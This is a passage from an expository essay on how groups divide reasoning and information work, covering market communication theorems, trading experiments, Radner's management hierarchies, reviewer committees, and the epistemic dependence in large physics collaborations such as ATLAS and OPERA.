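Economists have proved general versions of these examples. *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) traces the first results to Leonid Hurwicz, Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter, who studied convex economies. Roughly, these are economies in which goods are divisible, people prefer mixtures to extremes, and producing more does not make each unit cheaper. An allocation is efficient if nobody can gain without someone else losing. Hurwicz, Mount and Reiter showed that any method of confirming that an allocation is efficient needs at least as many numbers as a market uses, provided it does not encode several numbers as one. James Jordan later showed that the market is the only method that uses this few numbers and never leaves anyone worse off than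 if they had not traded.

Checking a proposed allocation can be much easier than finding it. As Sunder (2023) points out in *The importance of structural rationality*, Herbert Scarf proved in 1960 that adjusting prices step by step may never reach the right ones, even in a simple economy.

Nisan and Segal dropped the assumption of convexity. Suppose that two people divide L different items, and that the value of an item can depend in any way on which others come with it, as a left shoe is worth little without the right one. The items can form 2ᴸ − 1 bundles, which is more than a billion for 30 items. Nisan and Segal proved that any method guaranteed to find the best division must reveal a price for every bundle, which takes as much communication as a complete description of one person's preferences. This holds even if everyone reports truthfully.

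Accepting a worse division of the items reduces the communication needed, but only up to a point. Selling all the items as a single lot to the higher of two bidders secures at least half of the possible benefit. To guarantee more than half with 40 items, the bidders might have to send 16 gigabytes of data, which Nisan and Segal calculate would take 164 years of continuous typing.

That is a worst case, and most real goods do not depend on each other in arbitrary ways. If the items are substitutes, so that raising the price of one never reduces demand for another, one price per item is enough, and the bidders can find those prices with a manageable amount of communication. Under the slightly weaker condition that each item adds less value the more items a person already has, finding the exact best division can still require bidders to exchange exponentially many numbers. Even then, giving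 out the items one at a time to whoever gains most from each achieves at least half the maximum total benefit.

Marengo and Dosi's two teams faced a small example of the hard kind of problem, because they could improve their product only by switching together. Pricing each team's choice would not have shown them that they needed to switch at the same time.

### Traders who know only their own limit

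These theorems concern what communication can achieve in principle. Smith (1962), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, studied what people do in practice by running markets in classrooms over six years. He gave each buyer a card showing the most they could pay for one unit of an imaginary good, and each seller a card showing the least they could accept. Nobody saw anyone else's card. Any buyer or seller could call out an offer, and anyone on the other side could accept it.

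In the first test, the limits of the eleven buyers ranged from $0.75 to $3.25, as did those of the eleven sellers. Supply equalled demand at $2.00, but the rules didn't require anyone to trade at that price. Smith pointed out that the $3.25 buyer could have bought from the $3.25 seller, the $3.00 buyer from the $3.00 seller and so on, in which case everyone would have traded and nobody would have gained. Instead, the average price was $1.80 in the first trading period, $1.86 in the second, and $2.02 or $2.03 in the last three. In the fifth period, the six buyers with the highest limits bought from the six sellers with the lowest, a result that a planner who knew every limit could not have improved on.

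The trading rules affected the results. In a 1948 experiment, Edward Chamberlin had students walk around and bargain in pairs. Gjerstad and Shachat report in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* that prices were volatile and the students missed some of the possible gains from trade. Smith's traders, by contrast, could hear every offer and repeated the market several times.

Smith later used the name "Hayek hypothesis" for the prediction that people can realize the gains from trade with scattered information and no central direction. *Testing the Hayek hypothesis*, by Al-Ubaydli, Boettke and Albrecht, reviewed field experiments, which use participants or settings closer to real markets, and found that they mostly supported the hypothesis. In some settings, however, publishing price information or including experienced entrepreneurs made the market work less well.

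### Traders who bid at random

Smith's students were trying to make a profit, but *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) replaced people with programs that were not. Six sellers each asked a random price between their cost and 200, and six buyers each bid a random amount between zero and the good's value to them. The programs had no memory and did not learn. Sunder recalls that the strategy was a single line of code, and that he and Gode spent months looking for bugs because they didn't believe the results.

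Efficiency here means the traders' total gains as a percentage of the most they could have gained. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, gives these approximate figures:

| Traders | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| People | 99% |
| Random programs that could not trade at a loss | 99% |
| Random programs that could trade at a loss | 90% |

*On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand* (Brewer, Huang and colleagues, 1999) gives an example that helps explain the second row. The most eager buyer values the good at 140, the sixth values it at 65, and the market balances at a price between 55 and 60. A random bid by the first buyer is above 60 about 57 percent of the time, compared with only 8 percent for the sixth. The buyers who value the good most therefore tend to trade early, usually with low-cost sellers. Once they have left, only a narrow range of prices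 is possible, so the last trades must occur near the balancing price.

Brewer and colleagues then removed this effect. Whenever a participant used up a value or a cost, the experimenters passed it on to someone else, so the market never ran out of its most eager traders. Prices still settled near the predicted level when people traded, but not when the random programs did. Gjerstad and Shachat found that even in an ordinary market, the random programs' prices varied about five times as much as people's. Cliff and Bruten, in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that the programs' average price can be far from the predicted level when supply and demand are asymmetric. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* reports that the efficiency figure also depends crucially on a detail of the trading procedure that nobody had noticed.

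Gode and Sunder called the ban on losses a budget constraint and counted it as part of the market. Gjerstad and Shachat object that a market can stop a buyer from spending money she does not have, but cannot stop her from paying more than the good is worth to her, because only she knows what it is worth. Their objection seems right, since traders can achieve high efficiency without a strategy only if they know their own price limits and keep to them.

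With that correction, the experiments are good evidence that a group can reach a result that none of its members understands. A trader who knows one limit and hears the current offers has about as little context as a worker can have. The group succeeds partly because each trader can judge each trade separately, by whether it brings a gain, and the total gain is the sum of the individual gains. The experimenters also did a hard part of the job in advance by writing the limits on the cards. A manufacturer who buys tin has to work out what tin is worth to the business, and that takes the kind of experience Hayek had in mind.

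### Questions without a price

In all these cases people knew what they were dividing, whether tin, machine time or Smith's imaginary good. Someone who asks why a bridge collapsed, or whether a conjecture is true, starts without a list of goods, and nobody can bid for an idea before somebody has thought of it. An idea's value also depends on other ideas, since two lemmas may prove a theorem together but be useless apart, like the pair of shoes. And ten people can use the same lemma without using it up, so no shortage pushes up its price.

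Prices could still help with some of the work. A laboratory might use them to ration time on a microscope, and the users of a decomposition tree might use them to ration working time among its branches. Even there, each extra hour may add more benefit than the last, as in x², rather than less, as in 10x − x²/2, because half the time needed for a proof may produce nothing. People can also bet on a question, and the odds will combine some of what they know, but somebody has to write down the possible answers first, and a later event has to settle the bet.

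Hayek made an exception for science, allowing that a group of well-chosen experts might be best placed to command scientific knowledge, although he added that someone would have to choose them. His case for prices was about facts that somebody already has and only needs a reason to act on, but answering an open question may require a fact or an idea that nobody has yet.

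## Hierarchies as networks for processing information

Someone who needs a single answer from many people usually arranges them in a hierarchy, in which workers report to managers who combine the reports and pass the result up. Radner (1996), in *Bounded Rationality, Indeterminacy, and the Theory of the Firm*, estimated that more than a third of employees in American firms, and perhaps half, process information or support people who do. Economists have modelled firms as networks of people who can each read a limited amount in a given time. A decomposition tree is the same kind of network, so their results apply to it wherever their assumptions hold.

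### Adding a thousand numbers

Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, asked how a firm should connect managers of limited capacity so that few of them can process many items quickly. The simplest task is addition. A manager needs one step to read a number and add it to a running total. Sending the total to a colleague takes no time, but the colleague needs a step to read it. A manager working alone adds 1,000 numbers in 1,000 steps.

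Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, describe Radner's fastest arrangement. P managers share N numbers equally. When they have finished, every even-numbered manager sends her total to the odd-numbered manager before her, which halves the number still working. The rest renumber themselves and repeat this until one total remains. The whole process takes

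N/P + log₂P steps,

with the logarithm rounded up if P is not a power of 2. A hundred managers need 10 + 7 = 17 steps, and five hundred need 2 + 9 = 11. More conventional hierarchies are slower:

| Arrangement | Managers | Steps | Items read by all managers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One manager | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fastest tree | 100 | 17 | 1,099 |
| Fastest tree | 500 | 11 | 1,499 |
| One boss over 100 subordinates | 101 | 110 | 1,100 |
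| Two subordinates per manager | 127 | 28 | 1,126 |

The boss of 100 people spends 100 steps reading their totals, and Ought's worker with 100 assistants has the same problem. In the fastest tree, nobody waits. The top manager adds ten of the original numbers herself, then reads seven reports from people at every level below her. *The Hierarchical Organization of Management in the Firm* (Cukrowski, 1995) points out that Radner admitted such "skip-level reporting" did not seem to be widespread in companies.

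However many managers there are, they need at least 11 steps. After the first step, no manager's total covers more than one number. Each later step can at most double that coverage, because a manager reads only one report at a time. A total therefore covers at most 512 numbers after ten steps and 1,024 after 11. Radner called this limit the iron law of delay, but with enough managers even a million numbers take only 21 steps.

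The same result holds for any associative operation, one where (A∗B)∗C = A∗(B∗C), such as adding or finding the largest number. Managers can group the items however they like. Radner assumes that a report on 500 items takes no longer to read than a single item and leaves out nothing that the next manager needs.

Delay matters more if the facts change while people are working. Van Zandt and Radner (1996), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, give an example in which one manager should make each decision alone even if assistants cost nothing. When things change quickly, a manager may do better to read today's newspaper than to hear a subordinate's summary of the previous five days' news. A mathematical conjecture does not go out of date, so delay is a weaker objection to dividing up reasoning than to dividing up the running of a business.

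A business can also let its lower levels make some decisions. *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem* (Van Zandt, 1994) models a firm that distributes goods among 1,024 shops. If the central office makes the whole allocation, it uses data that are 14 periods old. If it divides the goods among 32 divisions of 32 shops, and each division allocates its share, the divisions use data that are only nine periods old, but the central office's data are 18 periods old and the firm does about 4 percent more calculation. This works because the shops' costs do not depend on one another, so the central office needs only a total for each division.

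### Specialists and the cost of talking

In Radner's model, dividing the work saves time but increases the total labour. In 1994 Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont studied firms in which dividing the work can also save labour, because people who handle one kind of information become faster at it. Suppose a firm receives ten sales reports and ten cost reports. One person handling both kinds needs ten minutes per report, or 200 minutes in total. Two specialists who need six minutes per report spend 120 minutes between them. Using specialists saves labour if they spend less than 80 minutes in total telling each other what they found.

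Their firms also receive new information continually, which favours a more regular pyramid. Garicano and Prat (2011), in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, illustrate this with batches of four items. Two managers can finish a batch in three steps, but one of them is busy throughout. Three managers, two of whom read two items each and report to the third, need four steps. But they can start a new batch every two steps, because the lower two are free while the third reads their reports.

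Communication may also fail. Garicano and Prat describe a model by Wouter Dessein and Tano Santos in which each worker notices changes that affect his own task, but colleagues must fit their work to his and may not receive his message. Let n be the number of tasks, t the number each worker handles and p the chance that a message arrives. If adapting to the change matters as much as fitting together, a worker should adjust by only this fraction of what the change calls for:

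1 / (1 + (n − t)(1 − p)).

If ten workers have one task each and half of their messages arrive, the fraction is 18 percent. It rises to 29 percent if each worker handles five tasks, or to 53 percent if each still has one task but nine in ten messages arrive. If no messages arrive, as between separate branches of a decomposition tree, the fraction falls to 10 percent. When work is finely divided and workers cannot talk to each other, they should therefore mostly keep to the original plan, even when they have seen something the planner did not know.

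Someone also has to choose the tasks and the channels. Radner recalled that in his earlier work on teams, even some simple problems quickly became intractable for the organizer making these choices. He thought the difficulty would be much worse in a real firm.

### Passing up the exceptions

Luis Garicano proposed a different reason for hierarchy in 2000, which is that it makes better use of rare knowledge. Workers learn to solve the common problems and take the others to a manager. The manager spends time on every question, whether or not she knows the answer. If workers solve a share F of their problems and a question takes a fraction h of the manager's time per period, she can serve n workers, where

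n × h × (1 − F) = 1.

If workers solve 80 percent of their problems and their manager needs a quarter of a period to answer each question, she can serve n = 1/(0.25 × 0.2) = 20 workers. If they solved 90 percent, she could serve 40.

It is worthwhile for a manager to learn to solve problems that are too rare for any worker to learn. If a solution is just worth learning for a lone worker when the problem comes up in one task in 100, it is just worth learning for a manager with 20 workers when the problem comes up in one task in 2,000. The same logic applies to further levels. If each manager can answer three-quarters of the questions, 5 percent of all problems remain, and a director who also needs a quarter of a period for each remaining problem can serve 80 workers and their four managers.

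Lorenzo Caliendo, Ferdinando Monte and Esteban Rossi-Hansberg tested this on French manufacturing firms in a 2015 study. If a firm adds a layer of management, the people below can pass on more problems and need to know less, so their wages should fall. On average, firms that added a layer paid less in the layers they already had, and firms that removed one paid more. Firms that grew a little without reorganizing also paid more, which makes it less likely that growth lowered wages. But wages are only an indirect measure of knowledge, and a reorganizing firm may change its pay for other reasons.

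The theory also makes predictions about technology. Software that makes it easier to look things up should let workers solve more problems themselves, whereas easier communication should make them ask for help more often. Garicano and Prat report that Bloom and colleagues, using data on plants in several countries, found evidence consistent with both predictions.

In these French firms, a worker passes a hard problem up to someone who knows more, while a worker in Ought's tree passes parts of it down to copies with exactly the same knowledge. The copies add time and attention but no expertise. Garicano's hierarchy is therefore evidence that a few experts can support many less knowledgeable people, but it provides little evidence about what equally knowledgeable people can do with more helpers.

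The model also requires workers to recognize the problems they cannot solve. In the Mathematical Tables Project this was easy, since anyone could see that a sum contained both red and black numbers. Suppose instead that workers fail to recognize half of the problems they cannot solve and hand in wrong answers. They now ask half as many questions, so the manager can serve 40 people instead of 20. A tenth of the firm's work is then wrong, even though the firm appears to be better run.

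### One approval or two

Managers also decide which proposals to accept. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) compared two ways of combining the decisions of fallible reviewers. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it, while in a polyarchy one approval is enough. If a single reviewer accepts a project with probability s, two independent reviewers accept it with probability s² in a hierarchy and 2s − s² in a polyarchy.

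Suppose a reviewer accepts 80 percent of good projects and 30 percent of bad ones, and that 100 out of 1,000 proposals are good:

| Rule | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted | Number accepted out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 30% | 80 good, 270 bad |
| Both of two | 64% | 9% | 64 good, 81 bad |
| Either of two | 96% | 51% | 96 good, 459 bad |
| At least two of three | 90% | 22% | 90 good, 194 bad |

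With the same two reviewers, the polyarchy accepts 32 more good projects and 378 more bad ones. It is the better choice only if a good project brings in about 12 times as much as a bad one loses. That may well be true of ideas for a proof, since a bad idea wastes an afternoon and a good one may settle the question, but it is seldom true of the final check on a bridge design. Sah and Stiglitz thought the conditions favouring polyarchies were more plausible than those favouring hierarchies. A decomposition tree can use both rules, accepting ideas freely early on and requiring several approvals at the end.

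The committee in the last row makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single reviewer. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, worked out how large such groups should be when each evaluation costs something. A theorem from engineering shows that a completely reliable system can be built from unreliable components, but Sah (1991) points out that this takes infinitely many components, and so an infinite cost.

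A finite number can still help a great deal. Schulte and Grüner let the managers in Radner's tree make mistakes while choosing the best of many alternatives. Suppose there are 1,024 candidates for a job, and a manager comparing two of them picks the worse one a tenth of the time. A manager who works alone, always comparing the apparent winner with the next candidate, ends up with the best one less than 1 percent of the time, because a good candidate seen early has to survive hundreds of comparisons. If 512 managers compare two candidates each and pass the winners up the tree, the best one faces only ten comparisons and wins 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰). The fastest tree also beat both the more conventional hierarchies that Schulte and Grüner tested.

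Their managers all want the same thing and are as likely to misjudge an obvious difference as a close one. Real managers would probably make most of their mistakes when comparing similar candidates, where a mistake does less harm. Cukrowski found that when errors matter and managers differ about what they are looking for, skip-level trees are no longer efficient in general.

These results all assume independent errors, but copies of one person would tend to make the same errors. The results also assume that each reviewer can judge a whole project or compare two whole candidates. A worker with bounded context may be unable to do this for a long argument.

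### What each level loses

Oliver Williamson argued in 1967 that a firm loses some control at every level because subordinates do not carry out everything their managers intended. If each level carries out 90 percent of what it was asked to do, 0.9⁶, or 53 percent, of the original intention is left after six levels. Ought's tree reaches the same figure with only three levels below the top, because a question goes down three levels and the answer comes back up.

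A firm can bear the loss of some useful work at each level if it grows. If every manager has ten subordinates, another level multiplies the number of workers by ten and the useful work by nine, although managers' pay may eventually cancel the gain. Growth doesn't make up for the loss when the goal is one correct answer. A factory can still make half as many cars if only half of its workers do something useful, but a proof with half of its steps missing doesn't establish its conclusion.

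The 90 percent figure is an illustration, and the loss need not be the same at every level. Van Zandt and Radner note that Williamson assumed managers' productivity instead of deriving it from what they do. Managers can also check the work they receive. If they recover half of what each level loses, 74 percent remains after six levels (0.95⁶). A flatter firm has fewer levels, but each manager has less time for each subordinate and may lose more. Losses on the way up can be larger than Williamson's proportions if subordinates leave out unwelcome news, as they have before some well-known disasters.

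### Whether an argument can be summarized

Radner's premise is the most demanding of these for a reasoning task, and it fails even for some simple calculations. Suppose three workers have to find the median, or middle value, of the numbers from 1 to 9:

| Worker's numbers | Worker's median |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 9 | 2 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 4 |
| 6, 7, 8 | 7 |

The median of the three reports is 4, but the true median is 5. All the workers are right about their own numbers, and their manager has combined the reports in a natural way.

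The manager can correct this without reading all nine numbers. She asks how many are at most 4, and the workers answer 2, 2 and 0, for a total of four. Then she asks how many are at most 5, and they answer 2, 3 and 0, for a total of five. The fifth smallest number must therefore be 5. These answers can be added, so Radner's tree could collect them quickly from a million workers. But the manager had to know that the first reports were not enough and what to ask next.

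With an argument, she may know neither. Suppose that two branches of a tree each find evidence that favours one explanation of an accident over another by ten to one. If the evidence is independent, the two findings together favour it by a hundred to one. If both branches relied on the same witness, they favour it by only ten to one. Because multiplication is associative, the findings could easily be multiplied together on their way up the tree, which would overstate the case tenfold. The correct figure depends on who the witnesses were, a detail that neither branch had any reason to think important.

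Mathematical arguments can fail in the same way. One worker shows that a = b. Another starts from (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b), divides both sides by a − b, and reports that a + b = b. The manager combines the results and gets 2b = b, or 2 = 1 when b = 1. The second worker's result holds only if a and b are different, but he left that condition out of his report.

If he had included it, the manager would have seen the conflict at once. A correctly stated lemma is about as close as an argument comes to a lossless summary, because it lists its conditions and people can use it without reading the proof. Radner's premise also holds when workers search different documents for the same fact, or check different cases of a claim and report whether the claim failed.

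For other arguments, workers could attach every assumption and source to their answers, but this would make the reports longer. If each of 1,000 workers relies on a different assumption, a complete report to the top lists 1,000 assumptions, which form 499,500 pairs to check for conflicts. Managers in between can shorten the list only by judging which assumptions might matter to branches they have not seen. Other workers could check the pairs, but each pair has to reach someone who can recognize a conflict.

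In 1934 the economist Nicholas Kaldor argued that a firm cannot increase its capacity to coordinate just by hiring more people. His reason, quoted by Van Zandt and Radner, was that each decision has to be compared with all the others and "must therefore pass through a single brain." Radner's tree shows that this is false for sums, since the top manager reads only 17 of the 1,099 items. Kaldor's reason is closer to the truth for an argument in which any two assumptions might conflict.

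## Knowledge that no individual holds: large physics collaborations

Kaldor's single brain would be little use in particle physics, where gathering the evidence for one measurement can take more work than one person could do in a lifetime. Physicists have to rely on colleagues for evidence they haven't examined and often couldn't assess. Philosophers call this reliance epistemic dependence. Physics collaborations show that a group can establish a fact that no member could establish alone, but their finished papers don't show how much each member had to learn to make this possible.

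### An experiment with 99 authors

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig uses the example of a physics article that had 99 authors and was three and a half pages long. It concerned charmed particles, which decay almost as soon as they form. William Bugg, one of the authors, described the experiment to him. Making equipment and improving the accelerator at Stanford took about 50 person-years, and physicists then spent perhaps another 50 collecting data. The team split into five regional groups, which looked through more than two million pictures and measured 300,000 interesting events to find 47 that showed charm. One group spent about 60 person-years on a third of the data. If the others worked at the same rate, the whole experiment took about 280 person-years. Bugg expected somebody to have a better technique within three years.

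The five groups did the same job on different pictures, much as de Prony's computers worked on different stretches of a table. But the experiment also depended on people with different skills. All 99 authors were experimentalists, who could not have made the changes to theory that their result might require. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither theorists nor experimentalists could have designed and built the equipment. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the article.

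Hardwig reduced the situation to five people:

- A knows that m.
- B knows that n.
- C knows that A knows m, and that m implies o.
- D knows that B knows n, that C knows o, and that n and o together imply p.
- E knows that D knows p.

This is a small decomposition tree, in which D combines answers from B and C, and C relies on A. On the usual analysis, a person knows something if it is true, she believes it and she has good reasons for it. If good reasons have to include the evidence, none of the five people knows p. Hardwig thought that philosophers must therefore accept either that people can know something without possessing the evidence for it, and perhaps without fully understanding it, or that the knower is the community of all five, and D can say only "we know". A philosopher could also deny that anyone knows p, but would then have to say the same about much of modern science.

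### Relying on what others know

Hardwig held that B's reasons for trusting A are not evidence for what A says, which is debatable. If B thinks a claim is as likely as not to be true, and A gets such questions right 95 percent of the time, then B should be 95 percent confident in the claim once A endorses it, which looks like the effect of evidence. Hardwig replied that B's hearing about A's evidence does not strengthen the case for the claim. He is right about the total evidence, because counting both A's observations and B's trust in A counts the same thing twice, but B has still learned something. Hardwig conceded that the dispute depends on what "evidence" means, and most of his argument requires only that B's reasons depend on A's.

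In a second paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig argued that B must trust A to be honest, competent and careful, and to judge the limits of her own knowledge correctly. B can usually check these things only by asking other people, whom he must trust in turn. Hardwig concluded that trust is often more basic to knowledge than evidence is.

Many philosophers accept that people can know things from testimony. People know their birthdays, for example, because somebody told them. The physics case is harder because nobody in Hardwig's chain started with all the evidence for p, whereas somebody present at the birth saw the whole event.

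People can also check some kinds of testimony better than others. In *Opaque and Translucent Epistemic Dependence in Collaborative Scientific Practice* (2014), Susann Wagenknecht calls a scientist's dependence on a colleague opaque if the scientist lacks the expertise to do or thoroughly assess the colleague's work, and translucent if she has it. Much collaboration falls in between. A physicist who works on calorimeters, which measure energy, may notice that a colleague's error estimate is implausibly small but be unable to produce a better one.

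### When the group is the knower

Other philosophers have developed Hardwig's suggestion that the community itself is what knows. Margaret Gilbert argues that a group believes something when its members are jointly committed to believing it as a body, even if some of them privately doubt it. Her account suits collaborations in which hundreds of people sign papers on analyses they did not follow. It also fits Miller's observation in *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* that philosophers of science care less about what a scientist personally believes than about what she publicly accepts for the sake of research. But people can jointly commit to something false or unsupported, so Gilbert's account explains group belief better than group knowledge.

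Alexander Bird emphasizes reliability instead. In *When is There a Group that Knows?*, he draws on research on distributed cognition to argue that a group can know something that no member knows if its members divide the work and its procedures filter out false results well enough. LSE's *Who Knows?* gives an example inspired by Bird, in which a physicist and a mathematician collaborate. The physicist establishes q, the mathematician proves that q implies p, and an assistant who understands neither result puts them in one paper and sends it off. The group may then know p before any of the three does. But if the physicist's result holds only at low temperatures and the mathematician assumed that it always holds, nobody is in a position to notice. The arrangement produces knowledge only if it includes a check that would catch such a mismatch.

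Bird also thinks science can still know a published result that everyone has forgotten, as long as scientists could look it up. Jennifer Lackey objects that such a community could learn the result but does not yet know it. Her objection seems right for practical purposes, because nobody will act on the result until somebody finds it.

Jeroen de Ridder sets a stricter condition in *Epistemic Dependence and Collective Scientific Knowledge* (2013). On his account, knowledge is collective if scientists depend on one another so strongly that only the group can meet the justification requirement for knowledge. The 99-author paper qualifies, and the classification of finite simple groups in mathematics might, but a result that one professor could have checked alone does not.

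Ronald Giere preferred to avoid naming a knower and say only that a result "is known". Uygun Tunc (2021), in *Collective scientific knowledge without a collective subject*, objects that if members cannot know what their collaboration found, either nobody learns from the most successful research or only some entity above the individuals does. Uygun Tunc holds that the collaboration produces the knowledge and individuals can then possess it, provided that the research process is reliable and a second reliable process subjects it to criticism. These two conditions matter more for factored cognition than who the knower is, because people can investigate whether a real collaboration meets them.

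### How ATLAS divides its work

ATLAS is a detector at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. It records the particles produced when protons collide in the Large Hadron Collider. A separate collaboration runs CMS, a differently designed detector on the other side of the ring. In ATLAS, an inner detector tracks charged particles, a calorimeter around it measures particles' energy, and an outer spectrometer measures muons, heavier relatives of electrons. Different groups are responsible for each part.

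Merz and Sorgner (2022), in *Organizational complexity in big science*, interviewed 30 members about how they organize their work. CERN runs the collider, so the collaboration can concentrate on the detector. A typical result then goes through four stages:

1. Detector groups keep their equipment running and calibrate it, for example by checking that a particle of known mass shows up at the right mass.
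2. "Combined performance" groups test the programs that turn electrical signals into electrons, muons and other objects, comparing simulated collisions with real ones.
3. A small analysis team uses those programs to study one process. It often hides the part of the data where a signal would appear until it has settled its method, so that hopes for a discovery cannot influence the choice.
4. Other members review the analysis, and the whole collaboration can comment on the draft before it goes to a journal.

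The standard programs help an analyst in the same way that Parnas's modules help a programmer. She needs to know how often a program mistakes something else for an electron, but doesn't have to work out how to recognize an electron herself. Relying on standard programs can mean forgoing better ones, however. One doctoral student told Merz and Sorgner about a new algorithm with results almost twice as good as the standard tool's. The student had heard that it hadn't become standard because it was more complicated.

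Agreeing on how to divide the detector into parts took much longer. *Justification and Interlaced Knowledge at ATLAS, CERN* (Tuertscher, Garud and Kumaraswamy, 2014) traces the process through interviews and two decades of minutes, notes and emails. ATLAS began in 1992 as a merger of two groups with competing designs. Review panels, some of which worked for one to two years, compared the options for each subsystem. In late 1994 the members agreed on provisional interfaces, which they expected to have to change and soon did.

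To save money and reduce risk, a working group cut the superconducting magnet from 12 coils to eight and its inner bore from 10 metres to 9.4. The other subsystems inside it had only 90 percent of the expected space, which left no room for the inner detector's electronics. A task force made room by opening gaps between the calorimeter and the muon spectrometer. Cables running near power supplies then picked up noise, so the engineers added shielding, but the extra material could disturb the calorimeter. The subsystems were nearly decomposable in Simon's sense, but the weak links between them still caused one problem after another.

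### A constant hum of discussion

ATLAS had no chief engineer who understood everything and could have foreseen this. According to Tuertscher and colleagues, members relied instead on "interlaced knowledge", pockets of shared knowledge within and between the groups. For example, the inner detector's engineers wanted to use binary ice as a coolant because it removed heat well. People working on other subsystems knew enough to point out the risks to their own, including water leaks, and the task force chose evaporative cooling.

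The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina had described similar habits in her fieldwork at CERN. In *The Care of the Self and Blind Variation*, she compared particle physicists with molecular biologists. When a procedure failed, the biologists tended to vary it until something worked, while the physicists worked hard to understand their own equipment and its errors. The physicists also reported to each other continually, which she called a "constant humming of the experiment with itself, about itself", a phrase that Merz and Sorgner quote.

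The order of meetings during ATLAS's collaboration weeks helped information spread. The working groups met first and reported to a plenary session that anyone could attend. The board, on which each institute had one vote, met last, so its members had heard the arguments before they voted. Between meetings, people wrote to each other on mailing lists. Tuertscher and colleagues collected 128,015 messages sent to these lists between 1993 and 2005, more than 25 a day.

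The panel for the muon spectrometer discussed less than other panels did. It listened to presentations without much questioning and recommended a design with hardly any explanation. Supporters of the rejected designs revolted. A second look showed that the recommended design was slightly better on paper, but that the panel had ignored serious problems with production and installation that supporters of the competing designs already knew about. The collaboration rejected the recommendation, and the panel started again with more open debate.

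Tuertscher and colleagues also analysed 2,419 technical notes. They estimated how much each group explained its choices by looking at words such as "because" and "therefore", and how far people's expertise overlapped by looking at the topics they wrote about. The calorimeter group scored higher on both at first, and the muon group caught up after the revolt. This is suggestive, but comparing two groups can't show that explaining choices caused the overlap, and the number of explanations is a poor measure of their quality.

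Some researchers contrast ATLAS with Hardwig's picture of people deferring to experts, because ATLAS members demanded reasons instead. But they did so when nobody yet knew which expertise the new detector would require. An analyst who uses a standard program twenty years later depends on colleagues much as Hardwig described.

### Two detectors and one mass

In July 2012 ATLAS and CMS both announced the discovery of a new particle, the Higgs boson. In 2015 they published a joint measurement of its mass. The paper had more than 5,000 authors, whose names and institutions filled 24 of its 33 pages. It combined four measurements, because each collaboration had studied both Higgs bosons that decay into two photons and those that decay into four leptons (electrons or muons). The masses are in gigaelectronvolts, the unit that physicists use for particle masses:

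| Measurement | Mass | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS, two photons | 126.02 | 0.51 |
| ATLAS, four leptons | 124.51 | 0.52 |
| CMS, two photons | 124.70 | 0.34 |
| CMS, four leptons | 125.59 | 0.45 |

ATLAS measured a higher mass from photons than from leptons, and CMS found the reverse. With only one detector, physicists might have wondered whether the two kinds of decay came from different particles. Because the detectors showed opposite patterns, chance was a better explanation.

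The usual way to combine independent measurements is to weight each by one over the square of its uncertainty. This gives 125.11 ± 0.22, close to the published 125.09 ± 0.24. Eight numbers therefore summarize years of work by thousands of people, almost as neatly as Radner's managers pass up their totals. But the weighted average is correct only if the errors are independent, and the eight numbers don't show whether they are. For the published value, physicists used a model with about 300 adjustable parameters, many of them for possible sources of error, and had to decide which sources the measurements shared.

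The two experiments are not entirely independent, because they use the same collider, the same theory and many of the same simulation programs. But they have different hardware and different people, so comparing their results is a much stronger check than having a second team analyse ATLAS's data.

### A planted signal and a loose cable

LIGO is an observatory that looks for gravitational waves with detectors in Washington State and Louisiana. Its organizers tested the whole collaboration by allowing a few authorized people to secretly move the detectors' mirrors to imitate a passing wave. Everyone knew that this might happen, but not when. In September 2010 the search programs flagged a strong signal within minutes, and the collaboration alerted astronomers. Over the next months members checked the instruments and calculated that noise would produce such an event less than once in 7,000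 years. They had a paper ready when the organizers revealed in March 2011 that the signal was fake.

Hundreds of people who each knew part of the system had worked together correctly, from work on the mirrors to drafting the paper. However, the fake signal imitated two dense objects spiralling together, which was one of the things LIGO had prepared to find. It tested whether the collaboration could carry out a plan, not whether it would recognize something unexpected. The collaboration also noticed a weaker signal planted in 2007, but decided the evidence did not justify announcing a discovery. Neither test could show how the collaboration would handle a convincing error of its own.

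OPERA, a collaboration of more than 150 physicists, studied neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost undisturbed, after they had travelled 730 kilometres from CERN to the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy. In September 2011, after months of internal checks, the collaboration reported that the neutrinos arrived 60.7 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The statistical uncertainty was 6.9 nanoseconds and the systematic uncertainty was 7.4, which combine to about 10. The effect was therefore about six times the uncertainty, and particle physicists normally require five times for a discovery. The paper did not offer an explanation and invited further investigation.

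Outsiders had reason to doubt the result. OPERA's neutrinos appeared to travel faster than light by about one part in 40,000. Light from a supernova seen in 1987 had travelled for about 168,000 years, so neutrinos at that speed would have arrived about four years before it. They arrived only a few hours before. This evidence was not conclusive, since the supernova neutrinos had much less energy, but it suggested that OPERA should keep looking for a mistake.

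In November the team repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses of neutrinos, which removed one possible source of error, and measured the neutrinos as arriving 62 nanoseconds early. Both measurements used the same timing system. An optical fibre carried the time signal from a GPS receiver on the surface to the detector underground, and its connector was not fully screwed in. Less light came through, so the circuit at the other end reacted about 73 nanoseconds late. The underground clock therefore ran behind and recorded the neutrinos as early. A smaller fault in another clock partly cancelled this error. OPERA made the problems public in February 2012, five months after the announcement. ICARUS, a separate detector in the same laboratory, soon measured neutrinos travelling at a speed consistent with that of light, and so did OPERA after repairs.

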